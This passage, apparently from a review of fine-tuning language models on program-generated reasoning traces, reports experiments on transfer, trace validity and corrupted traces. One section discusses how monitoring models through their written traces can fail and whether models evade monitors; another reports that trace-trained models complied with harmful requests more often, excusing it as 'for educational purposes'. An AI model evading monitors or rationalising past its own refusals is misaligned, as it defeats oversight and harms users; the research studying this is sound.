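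The gains were largest on tests that required the trained skill. Qwen2.5's score rose from 68.4% to 87.6% on a task about following objects as people swap them, but only from 87.2% to 92.8% on puzzles about who is telling the truth. In mathematics, execution traces helped about as much as ordinary worked solutions. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 45.0% on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark after training on Tulu 3 alone, 50.8% with TracePile first and 51.1% with worked solutions first. But on predicting a program's output, which is very close to the TracePile training task, it scored 35.5% with TracePile and 17.4% with the worked solutions.

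Chen and colleagues also report much larger gains over base models that had no instruction training. On RuleTaker, a set of true-or-false questions about short lists of rules, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.3% to 45.6%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the base model was mostly failing to give a usable answer. When both models had Tulu 3 instruction training, the score rose only from 61.5% to 67.0%, so most of the 40-point gain evidently came from learning the answer format.

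### From logic proofs to other subjects

Researchers used program-written logic exercises to teach reasoning well before the current reasoning models appeared. The Artificial Argument Corpus of 2021 consists of single deductive steps. According to *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), models trained on the 2021 corpus improved at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but did not generalize well to harder logic tests.

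*Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2024) reports broader gains with longer and more varied proofs. Its generator builds a random proof of up to eight steps from about 50 rules of deduction, such as the rule that "F" and "if F then G" together give "G". It then replaces the letters with content made from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and picks an English template for each formula. The resulting facts are usually nonsense, which prevents the model from relying on what it already knows.

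It also adds as many as 20 distractors. For example, if the proof uses a rule that requires both F and G, a distractor may supply only F. In each example, which is generated without a language model, the input is the facts and a hypothesis, and the target is the list of steps followed by a verdict.

Morishita and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 models for one epoch on 100,000 of these proofs and no other data. They then tested the models on 31 existing benchmarks, usually with five worked examples in the prompt.

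| Average score on | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 42.8% | 52.2% | 57.4% | 66.1% |
| Mathematics | 39.6% | 43.2% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Code | 35.4% | 38.0% | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.4% | 70.7% | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| Other, mostly knowledge questions | 60.7% | 61.5% | 67.7% | 68.5% |
| All 31 benchmarks | 47.9% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 64.4% |

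This is the strongest evidence here that purely rule-generated traces can transfer. The largest gains were on the logic tests, as one would expect, because those tests share vocabulary and sub-steps with the proofs. Mathematics and code share much less with the proofs, so the gains of three to six points there are harder to explain by overlap. The larger model also improved from 84.0% to 95.7% on a test of abduction (guessing the missing premise behind a conclusion), although it was fine-tuned only on deduction.

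Layout alone doesn't account for this. When Morishita and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on PARARULE-Plus, an older set of program-written deductions, its average score rose only from 47.9% to 48.1%. Training on RuleTaker raised it to 50.1%. Both sets have small vocabularies, two deduction rules and proofs of one to five steps, so the features the team emphasizes cannot explain why RuleTaker worked better.

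The ablations also count slightly against the idea that models learn to reason in long chains. A version of the new corpus with only one-step proofs still raised the average to 51.1%, keeping about three quarters of the gain. Removing the distractors lowered the average the most, to 50.6%. Perhaps much of what transferred was the habit of checking whether a conclusion follows at all.

Some of the gain may come from learning what kind of answer to give. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the larger model improved by 10.7 points with written reasoning and no examples in the prompt, but by only 1.5 points with three examples. The smaller model, however, gained less without examples (2.2 points) than with them (3.4 points).

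The main comparison was between the trained model and the same model before training, so it doesn't separate the effect of the written proofs from that of the problems and verdicts. The result also depended on the optimizer, the method that adjusts the model's parameters. Morishita and colleagues used one that keeps parameters close to their original values, because they feared that invented facts would displace real ones. With an ordinary optimizer, the models performed worse than before training.

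### From arithmetic to questions about the world

A more recent test had a mostly negative result. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) mainly studied RL on program-generated questions about fictional worlds, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the person who likes birdwatching?" This training improved small models' answers to real questions that require combining several facts.

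Their SFT comparison used problems from GSM-∞ instead of those questions. GSM-∞ generates arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on solutions requiring 2 to 20 operations. To test transfer, they ran these models on HotpotQA, where a typical question draws on two Wikipedia paragraphs that appear in the prompt among irrelevant ones. The HotpotQA scores in the table measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

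| Model and test | Before | SFT on worked solutions | RL on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, new GSM-∞ problems | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.6B, HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| 1.7B, new GSM-∞ problems | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| 1.7B, HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT overfits to the arithmetic and fails to teach models to combine facts. The contrast within each row is striking, especially for the smaller model, which learned the arithmetic better from SFT than from RL but transferred less of it. However, the HotpotQA scores have standard errors of about 2 points, so the smaller model's gain of 4.3 points after SFT may be real, while the larger model's loss of 1.8 may be chance.

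The experiment covers only one kind of trace, one test of transfer and two very small models, and the researchers left most SFT settings at their defaults. The arithmetic solutions used for training also have little in common with the Wikipedia test. Training on traces for the birdwatching questions would have been a fairer test of whether SFT can teach models to combine facts, because those questions also involve looking up one fact and using it to find the next.

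### Operations in new combinations

A pretrained model may have already seen problems like the ones used to test it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this by training transformers from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. The first moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the rule-generated trace is the intermediate string.

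On combinations from the training set, the models got the whole trace and answer right every time. The most informative test held out one combination, moving the first letter to the end twice. In training, the models had practised this operation both before and after the alphabet shift. They wrote the intermediate string correctly in every case but got the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Given APPLE, such a model would write PPLEA and might then shift the alphabet instead of moving the next letter, because the shift had followed this step in training.

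In another test, the models trained on the operations in one order and had to perform them in the other. They always wrote the intermediate string for the order they had trained on. Their answers were still all correct because the order doesn't affect the result, so scoring only the answers would have made the models seem to generalize perfectly.

Both results look like format imitation, or at best a procedure tied to a few fixed sequences. Other failures in the same study are weaker evidence of this. When the training set contained only the alphabet shift, the models scored zero on problems with the other operation. Their training gave no information about what that operation does, so even a perfect reasoner would have failed.

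Zhao and colleagues support their view with a bound on the expected loss on test problems:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky training set. $\Delta$ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under the bound, performance may get worse as $\Delta$ grows but need not. For an entirely new family of problems, $\Delta$ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least $2B$. The bound is then uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed $B$.

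The failure on new combinations also conflicts with the results of Yao and colleagues, whose transformers combined held-out facts almost perfectly after training on traces. One likely reason is that Yao and colleagues used 200 relations, so a model could hardly treat every pair as a separate task, whereas a model with only three combinations to learn can easily memorize which operation follows which. Zhao and colleagues also found that the models quickly learned an unseen combination when about 15 in every 100,000 fine-tuning examples showed it. They see this as a sign that the models depend on similar training data, but quick learning would also be expected if the models had already learned both operations and lacked only the link between them.

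The writer Sean Goedecke objected in a blog post that a toy example cannot support broad conclusions about reasoning models, partly because reasoning probably requires language. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same letter problems and found similar trends. This answers part of the objection, but the models' knowledge of language was still no help in solving the problems. The researchers acknowledge that failures may look different in richer settings.

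A model may fail on problems with new symbols even if it has learned the right procedure. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that the embeddings of tokens absent from training collapse to nearly the same values during training. If a test uses several of these tokens as variable names, the model can barely tell the variables apart. Programs that generate traces can reduce this risk by drawing names from a large vocabulary, as Morishita and colleagues did.

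### Only a strategy in common

The strongest transfer from a puzzle came from model-written traces. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, had Qwen3-32B solve 20,000 Countdown games with long written reasoning. They then fine-tuned base models on only these traces for eight epochs. The table shows the models' scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
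|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 77.8% → 91.5% | 76.8% → 87.6% | 53.7% → 54.5% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 14.7% → 41.7% | 12.0% → 26.0% | 1.7% → 2.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% → 43.8% | 29.1% → 32.8% | 17.6% → 22.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 44.1% → 53.0% | 39.7% → 41.6% | 20.9% → 25.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% → 65.4% | 55.2% → 56.6% | 34.3% → 47.5% |
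| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% → 61.3% | 54.8% → 52.3% | 51.1% → 39.6% |

Countdown uses only basic arithmetic, so Qwen3-14B could not have learned the science or most of the mathematics in these tests from the games. Ren and colleagues attribute the gains to procedures in the traces, such as breaking a problem down, checking a result and backtracking.

Another of their datasets gives a rough idea of how much of the improvement comes from learning layout. It contained real mathematics problems with tidy step-by-step solutions, also written by Qwen3-32B, but without the long exploratory reasoning. Training on these solutions raised Qwen3-14B to 82.4% on MATH500 and 17.0% on AIME 2024. A model can learn to present a mathematical answer at least as well from these solutions as from the Countdown traces. But the Countdown traces raised the scores by another 9 and 25 points, so the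 exploratory text evidently made a difference.

It is less clear whether training on the traces taught the model to explore. Qwen3-14B may have acquired these habits in pretraining, and the training may only have led it to use them at length. The InternLM results are compatible with this explanation, since that model has more parameters but started far behind in mathematics, and the same traces hardly helped it there. Ren and colleagues argue that search and checking are useful only to a model that knows enough about the subject. The traces did raise InternLM's score on MMLU-Pro by 13 points, more than for either Qwen model, but they lowered its score on following instructions by 11.

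The researchers tested the role of capability more directly by training Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same 20,000 mathematics problems, with long traces from Qwen3-32B. The 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models improved less. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only marginally or got worse on every benchmark.

The small model's output looked like careful work but lacked the substance. In one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. On 11 long training traces, the 14-billion-parameter model most outperformed the small one at predicting words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which often mark a decision about what to do next. The small model had learned to carry out individual calculations but was worse at predicting when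 to switch approach.

These results weaken Kabra and colleagues' case against SFT. Their models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and even rich model-written traces produced almost no transfer in the larger one. The same experiment might have had a different result with a model above 1.7 billion parameters.

Transfer can also be harmful. After training on the long mathematics traces, all three models in the table complied with harmful requests more often. The increase was much smaller when the researchers removed the exploratory reasoning from the same training examples. Qwen3-14B's reasoning also included excuses for answering, such as that the information was "for educational purposes". A phrase detector flagged such self-justification in 67% of its responses, whether or not it complied, compared with 31% after training without the exploratory text and 6% before any fine-tuning. Ren and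 colleagues suspect that the traces teach models to persist in getting around obstacles, and that the models then treat their own refusals as obstacles.

### Whether a solver's traces would do the same

None of the four datasets that Ren and colleagues compared contains solver-written traces, so rule-generated traces cannot explain their Countdown result. But Gandhi and colleagues showed that a program can record its search for a Countdown solution, including the dead ends. If what transfers is the pattern of trying, checking and backtracking, training on such logs should work too.

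Rule-generated traces may help less on new kinds of problem than traces from a language model. A solver's log contains dead ends but no mistakes to repair, whereas a trace from Qwen3-32B can include an arithmetic slip and its correction, and correcting mistakes is useful in any subject. The log of a solver that tries options in a fixed order also contains no reasons for its choices, while a language model's trace may include reasons why one combination of numbers looks promising.

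The wording of the traces may also affect transfer. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" appear in many kinds of pretraining text, so training a model to use them on Countdown could also make them more likely in a physics problem. A line such as "create 0 1 c1 c3" has no obvious use there. A template could add the more natural phrases to rule-generated traces, but a model might then learn to produce them at regular intervals whether or not anything needed checking.

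By contrast, Morishita and colleagues trained models on logic proofs in which a program wrote every step, and the models still improved at mathematics and code. Those gains were smaller than the best Countdown results, though the models and test conditions differed too much for a direct comparison. Solver traces in ordinary language can probably produce some transfer in a capable model, but they seem less likely to match traces from a strong reasoning model.

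A direct test would fine-tune separate copies of one base model on the same 20,000 Countdown games, one with Qwen3-32B's traces, one with a solver's search written in plain English, and one with solver traces swapped between games. If the copy trained on the solver's search came close to the Qwen3 copy on mathematics and science, the search pattern would account for most of the improvement. If the copy trained on swapped traces did equally well, the improvement would come mainly from the style of the text.

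## Checks of the generated steps against the rules

Most of the experiments so far scored only final answers, so they cannot show whether the steps before an answer were right. Checking the steps helps distinguish a learned procedure from an imitated format.

### Replaying a search log

Valmeekam and colleagues audited two transformers that they had trained from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. Each had about 380 million parameters and was trained on 500,000 mazes with program-generated A\* logs. One was trained only on mazes without loops, and the other on grids where 30–50% of the cells, chosen at random, were walls.

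Their checker replays each log and records only the first error, because one wrong step can make many later ones fail. The table illustrates each error with the three-by-three maze used earlier to explain A\* logs. That maze has its start at (0, 0), its goal at (2, 0) and a wall at (1, 0). The percentages cover 5,000 test mazes of five kinds, most of them unlike the mazes each model trained on.

| First error | Example | Loop-free model | Random-wall model |
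|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | `create 0 1 c1`, with one cost missing | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Closes a cell that is not open | `close 1 1` before any line creates (1, 1) | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Path does not match the log | The log goes through (1, 1), but the path skips it | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Enters a wall | `create 1 0` | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Never closes the goal | The log stops at (2, 1) | 0.1% | 0.8% |
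| Uses a closed cell again | `close 0 0` a second time | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Creates a cell that is not a neighbour | `create 1 1` straight after `close 0 0` | 0% | 0.1% |
| No error | | 42.6% | 39.7% |

In the cases with mismatched paths, the log broke no rule of A\*, but the model gave a different path from the one the log led to. The model evidently does not always take its answer from the log.

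### Validity on each kind of maze

Three of the test sets had no loops, so exactly one route connected any two cells. Wilson's algorithm samples evenly from all such mazes, Kruskal's produces many short dead ends, and depth-first generation produces long corridors. The other two sets had loops; one used a "drunkard's walk", which carves out open caves, and the other used random walls. The loop-free model was trained on Wilson mazes.

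| Test mazes | Loop-free model: correct paths | Valid logs among these | Random-wall model: correct paths | Valid logs among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 97.7% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 83.2% | 97.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Depth-first | 54.0% | 92.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard's walk | 0% | – | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls | 0% | – | 56.2% | 81.1% |

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a log's validity does not reliably predict a correct path. Their standard is strict, since it would require every correct path to come with a valid log. On loop-free mazes, 92–98% of the first model's correct paths followed a log with no errors, which a model that had copied only the look of A\* could hardly achieve.

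The loop-free model's complete failure on the other two sets counts less against it because its training logs never showed what to do when A\* reaches a cell by two different routes. This never happens in a maze without loops. In contrast, the random-wall model had its lowest validity on the kind of maze it trained on. This may be because several routes lead to the goal in such mazes, so the model can find a correct path despite an error in the log.

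A second random-wall model, trained from a different random start, had similar accuracy. Its published validity figures are much lower, at 19–62%, but each is just below the matching accuracy figure, so they are probably percentages of all mazes rather than of correct paths. If so, 91–98% of its correct paths had valid logs, and the problem may be smaller than the first random-wall model's results suggest.

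The team also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A\* steps that a program again wrote as English sentences. It solved at least 99% of the mazes in each of the three loop-free sets, and every correct path came with a valid trace. In the caves it solved 53.4%, but only a third of those paths had valid traces. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can learn the procedure, at least for mazes that need only the parts of A\* that appeared in training.

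### Longer searches than in training

To test longer searches, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a separate model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A\* logs had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens.

| Length of the A\* log | Correct paths | Valid logs among these |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

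The model made more errors per token on logs longer or shorter than those in its training range. Some decline in accuracy with length is inevitable because longer logs give more chances for error. But if the error rate per token were constant and a typical log in the training range had 2,250 tokens, accuracy would be about 48% at 4,250 tokens, three times the observed figure. It would also be at least 84% below 1,000 tokens, where the model reached only 72.8%.

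The researchers say the model learned the style of the algorithm without its underlying mechanisms. It might be more accurate to say it learned a procedure that works reliably only at familiar lengths. Transformers often perform badly at text positions beyond those in training, so some of the drop may have little to do with A\*.

A long trace was also more a sign of an unfamiliar maze than of a hard one. On Wilson mazes, the 500,000-maze model wrote longer traces where A\*'s were longer, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean the same order). On random-wall mazes, the correlation was 0.02. The team then tested the model on 100 trivial mazes in which the start and goal lay in open space. It solved five, and often wrote until it hit its limit of 32,000 tokens.

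### The case that iGSM models learn to reason

Researchers disagree about what good traces on iGSM's synthetic word problems prove. Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on program-written solutions of up to 15 operations and tested it on problems of up to 23. They counted a solution as correct only if its answer, arithmetic and dependencies were all correct. The model solved 99% of 15-operation problems and 77% of 23-operation problems.

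The model's solutions almost never included an unnecessary quantity. Since the model cannot delete a line it has written, Ye and colleagues argue that it must work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing. To look for such a plan, they froze the model and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations to predict whether the answer depended on a named quantity.

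For 15-operation problems, the probe was right 99.8% of the time before the model began writing the solution. Other probes could detect which quantities depended on which, even before the question appeared and even for quantities irrelevant to the answer. Probes on an untrained network did worse, so the information must have come largely from training.

The number of layers also affected accuracy. After training on problems of up to 21 operations, a 20-layer model solved 87% of 32-operation problems, while a four-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27%. Probes on early layers identified necessary quantities close to the question, and probes on later layers were more accurate for those further back. This is consistent with the model tracing dependencies backwards, layer by layer, without writing anything down.

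Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, rejected most of these conclusions. The problems all use the same few sentence patterns, and because the arithmetic is modulo 23, seven children with 20 cookies each have two cookies in total. Davis considered longer problems of the same kind a weak test of generalization. He was not surprised by the model's hidden knowledge of dependencies, since it probably helps the model predict the next token. He accepted without criticism only the finding that the model writes the shortest solutions.

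The objection about realism limits what iGSM results can show about ordinary word problems, but it matters less here because the question is whether a model can learn a procedure from a program's traces.

### A correct answer after a wrong step

Puduppully and colleagues trained a similar model on valid, minimal traces and scored its answers and traces separately. A valid trace passes the four checks described earlier, which cover letters, inputs, arithmetic and the final quantity.

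One problem asks how much stationery there is at a school called Eastside Secondary. The table shows the relevant lines from the model's trace.

| Quantity | Computation in the trace | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology labs at Eastside | f = 2 + 15 = 17 | Correct |
| Document boxes per athletic backpack | W = f = 17 | Wrong input: it should equal the number of classrooms at another school, which is 0 |
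| Stationery per casual backpack | o = 0 | Correct |
| Stationery per public administration classroom | c = g × o = 0 × 0 = 0 | Wrong input: g counts athletic backpacks, but o is for casual ones |
| Stationery per sociology lab | A = 15 × o = 0 | Correct |
| Stationery at Eastside | 17 × A + 4 × c = 0 | Correct answer |

Every line is well formed and the arithmetic is right, so a reader can find the errors only by comparing the trace with the problem. The first error doesn't affect the answer because the trace never uses W again, and the second doesn't because there are no athletic backpacks.

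Such cases were rare at the lengths used in training but common at longer lengths. Each row covers 4,096 problems, and the last column gives Ye and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answer and valid trace | Invalid traces among correct answers | Correct and valid in the original study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% | 91.8% |
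| 21 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 12.5% | 87.9% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 53.2% | 21.4% | 84.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% | 76.8% |

More steps alone cannot explain the decline. If steps fail independently, the overall share of valid traces implies that each operation was right 99.9% of the time in 15-operation problems but only about 96% of the time in 23-operation problems. At that 99.9% rate, about 98% of the 23-operation traces would have been valid, but only 42% were.

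The 31.6% needs some qualification because 352 of the 750 invalid traces behind it did not parse, some because of a slip as small as a capital letter in place of a lower-case one. Another 14 misused or redefined a letter. The remaining 384, about 16% of all correct answers, were well formed and arithmetically correct but did not match the problem.

The problems also make it easy to reach the right answer after a wrong step. In 234 of the 750 traces, the wrong input led to the same value as the right one, and in 119 the trace later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Zeros are so common in iGSM that always answering 0 would score about 15%. In ordinary school mathematics, fewer wrong steps would lead to the right answer.

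The figure cannot apply to the original model either. Ye and colleagues found that it gave a correct answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of the hardest problems, so it could have given a correct answer with an invalid trace on at most 23.2%. The new model was trained with the same recipe but did much worse on long problems, and doubling its training hardly changed this. The rate of invalid traces evidently varies widely between models.

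Even on the hardest problems, the answer was correct after 94% of valid traces, compared with 32% of invalid ones. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt the steps behind a correct answer to an unusually long problem, but it does not show that steps and answers are unrelated.

### Whether short solutions show planning

The training traces in iGSM contain only necessary steps, so the model might write short solutions just because it copies them. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not. On 15-operation problems, this model included an average of 2.45 of the 2.66 unnecessary quantities available, while the model trained on minimal traces included almost none.

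This shows that training determines whether a model leaves things out, but not how it decides what to leave out. Even a model that imitates short solutions has to identify the necessary quantities in a new problem. The longer traces lowered accuracy on 15-operation problems to 86.5%, but unexpectedly raised it on 23-operation problems to 68.7%, compared with 58.0% after minimal traces. A second pair of runs showed a gap in the same direction. Perhaps practice at writing more steps per problem made long solutions more familiar.

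Changing the question is a better test of planning. Every training question asks about the end of a chain of calculations, so a model could leave out irrelevant quantities without using the question, by always working to the end of the chain. In the earlier manatee example, changing the question from a salt marsh's organs to a manatee's salivary glands makes the last two steps unnecessary. A model that always follows the chain will still compute those steps, but will leave out the walruses as before.

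Puduppully and colleagues kept each problem's text but asked about a randomly chosen quantity. They also built larger problems with more irrelevant sentences. The table shows how often correct answers to problems generated with 20 operations came with at least one unnecessary step.

| Problems | Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| With more irrelevant sentences | 1.3% | 9.6% |

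When the questions were changed, 89–97% of the unnecessary quantities that the model computed belonged to the original chain, although only 18–28% of the available unnecessary quantities did. The researchers conclude that minimality in iGSM reflects how the questions are posed, and that the standard test cannot distinguish it from planning.

They are right about the standard test, but their own results also support Ye and colleagues. With changed questions, more than 90% of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps. A model that always computed the whole chain would have added steps far more often. Some of these solutions may have followed the old chain and stopped at the quantity in the question, but that would often leave extra steps where the chain branches. The model most likely uses the question, with a bias towards the kind of question it trained on.

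Ye and colleagues had also tried changed questions and found extra steps. In 15-operation problems, their probe had already marked about two thirds of the unnecessary quantities in those steps as needed. They took this as evidence that the model plans, sometimes badly. The bias towards the old chain helps explain the bad plans, so the two accounts are more compatible than they first appear.

### Invalid steps and hidden computation

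An audit can prove that the written steps are not a derivation of the answer, but not that the model did no useful computation, since a transformer can compute things that it never writes down. For example, the models that Xie and colleagues trained on answers alone solved many Knights and Knaves puzzles without writing any steps.

In one invalid iGSM trace, the model should have multiplied by a quantity equal to 0 that it had never defined. It wrote the letter for a different quantity, equal to 13, but then used 0 in the calculation. Perhaps it had the right value internally and chose the wrong letter, though 0 is also the best guess in these problems.

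A valid trace doesn't prove that the model used it. The model might reach the answer internally and write correct steps alongside it. To find out, researchers have to change the steps or the training traces and see how the answers are affected. For example, models trained on swapped or partly shuffled traces can keep a surprising amount of their accuracy.

Whether a trace counts as valid also depends on the checker. In the iGSM audit, 20 traces at 15 operations counted as valid despite a wrong answer. In a similar case, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The checker accepted this because the model had used all the right inputs.

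### Reading traces to monitor a model

Developers and outside investigators read traces to look for deception, cheating or dangerous plans. Puduppully and colleagues recount that in August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that drew on the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. The investigators reported that the agents coordinated and that, in one trace, an agent considered sacrificing its own success for the group.

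The audits show several ways that checking a model's reasoning by reading its traces can fail. A monitor that works well on familiar tasks may be much less reliable on harder ones, where its users probably need it most. A correct answer can come after invalid steps, and proofreading the trace alone is not enough to find them. About half of the invalid traces behind correct answers to the hardest iGSM problems had no visible fault, and none of the 750 traces contained an arithmetic error. A reader has to compare each step with the original problem, which is much harder for a long trace in ordinary language.

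People may also trust traces too readily. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with users who could not check the answers themselves. Seeing a trace or a summary of one made them more likely to accept an answer, even when it was wrong. Kambhampati and colleagues recommend verifying the solution itself rather than relying on the trace to decide whether to trust it.

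That advice is sound when a program can check the solution. It helps less when a model may be planning something harmful, because there may be no solution to check until the harm is done. A trace can reveal such a plan even if some of its steps are invalid, so the error rates in these audits don't measure how often a monitor would miss misconduct. Puduppully and colleagues accept that monitoring can be useful with imperfect traces, and caution against extrapolating from small models trained on synthetic problems to the most advanced ones.

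Other research they cite found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks they cannot do without written steps. Such tasks are the most promising for monitoring because the model has to write out some of its work. But written steps can be necessary without being correct, so developers would still need to measure how reliable the traces are on tasks as hard and unfamiliar as those they want to monitor.

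## Experiments that corrupt the training traces

To test whether models learn from the content of their training traces, researchers have replaced each problem's trace with another problem's, scrambled the steps or inserted errors. These changes should lower a model's accuracy if it learns from the content. If it benefits only from the traces' layout, or from having extra tokens to compute with before the answer, corrupted traces should work about as well as correct ones. In most of these experiments, the final answers in the training data stay correct, so the model can still learn from those.

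A fair test therefore needs two comparison models, one trained on correct traces and one on answers alone. If both models perform equally well, the correct traces add no benefit that corruption could remove.

### Swapped logs in mazes

Valmeekam and colleagues kept each maze and its correct path but replaced the A\* log between them with one from another maze. Such a log usually starts from the wrong cell and runs through walls. They trained the same transformer design as in their audit, again from scratch on 500,000 mazes. The table shows the share of test mazes solved.

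| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None (answers alone) | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

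Among models trained on Wilson mazes, those given swapped logs were about as accurate on mazes without loops as those given correct logs, and both were far more accurate than models trained on answers alone. Among models trained on random-wall mazes, the swapped-log models did better than the correct-log models on every kind of maze. Repeating the random-wall runs from a different random start gave the same ordering, and reshuffling the logs gave similar accuracy. None of the logs that the swapped-log models wrote was valid for its maze, so these models were not finding their paths by writing out A\*.

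The random-wall results have no answer-only comparison, so they don't show how much either kind of log helped. Swapping also leaves some content in place, because a log from another maze still shows which cells are neighbours and how costs grow along a route. A model trained from scratch has to learn even that the cell (4, 7) is next to (4, 8), and a log contains many examples of such neighbouring cells.

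Swapping only some of the logs gave lower accuracy than swapping all of them. In runs with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the logs swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every log swapped, accuracy was at least as high as with correct logs. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A mixed training set may also be harder to learn from, because the log describes the right maze only some of the time and the model has to learn when to rely on it.

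The same comparison with Qwen3-8B, the pretrained model from their audit, gave a different picture.

| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| None (answers alone) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 98.2% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

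The researchers call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because training on swapped traces greatly improved on the base model. But training on answers alone did as well or better on every kind of maze except random walls, where both scored below 1%. Swapped traces therefore added nothing useful, while correct traces raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% to 99%, so this model benefited from the content of the traces rather than their format. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included mazes, leaving it only to learn how to present the answer.

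### Swapped and scrambled solutions in arithmetic

Puduppully and colleagues ran the same kind of test on iGSM's word problems. They trained small transformers from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations and changed only the traces. For some models, they replaced each problem's trace with one from an unrelated problem. For others, they put all the tokens from the first 10–100% of each trace's sentences in random order and left any later sentences intact.

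| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
| First 75% scrambled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| All scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
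| None (answers alone) | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces scored well in the first column, where 57% of the test problems need no more than five operations. On problems that need 20 or more, it scored only 16–17%, barely above the 15% a model would get by always answering 0. Swapping in traces with the right number of operations made almost no difference, so mismatched length did not cause the low scores.

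The swapped-trace model's output suggests that its answers no longer depended on the trace. It wrote nearly the same trace for a problem about a shark's bones and another about the animals in a newt enclosure. Both traces were about chicken wings in canned broth, with every quantity equal to 0, yet the model then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. An unrelated trace cannot be predicted from the problem, so a model that always picks the most likely token may write the same text for different problems.

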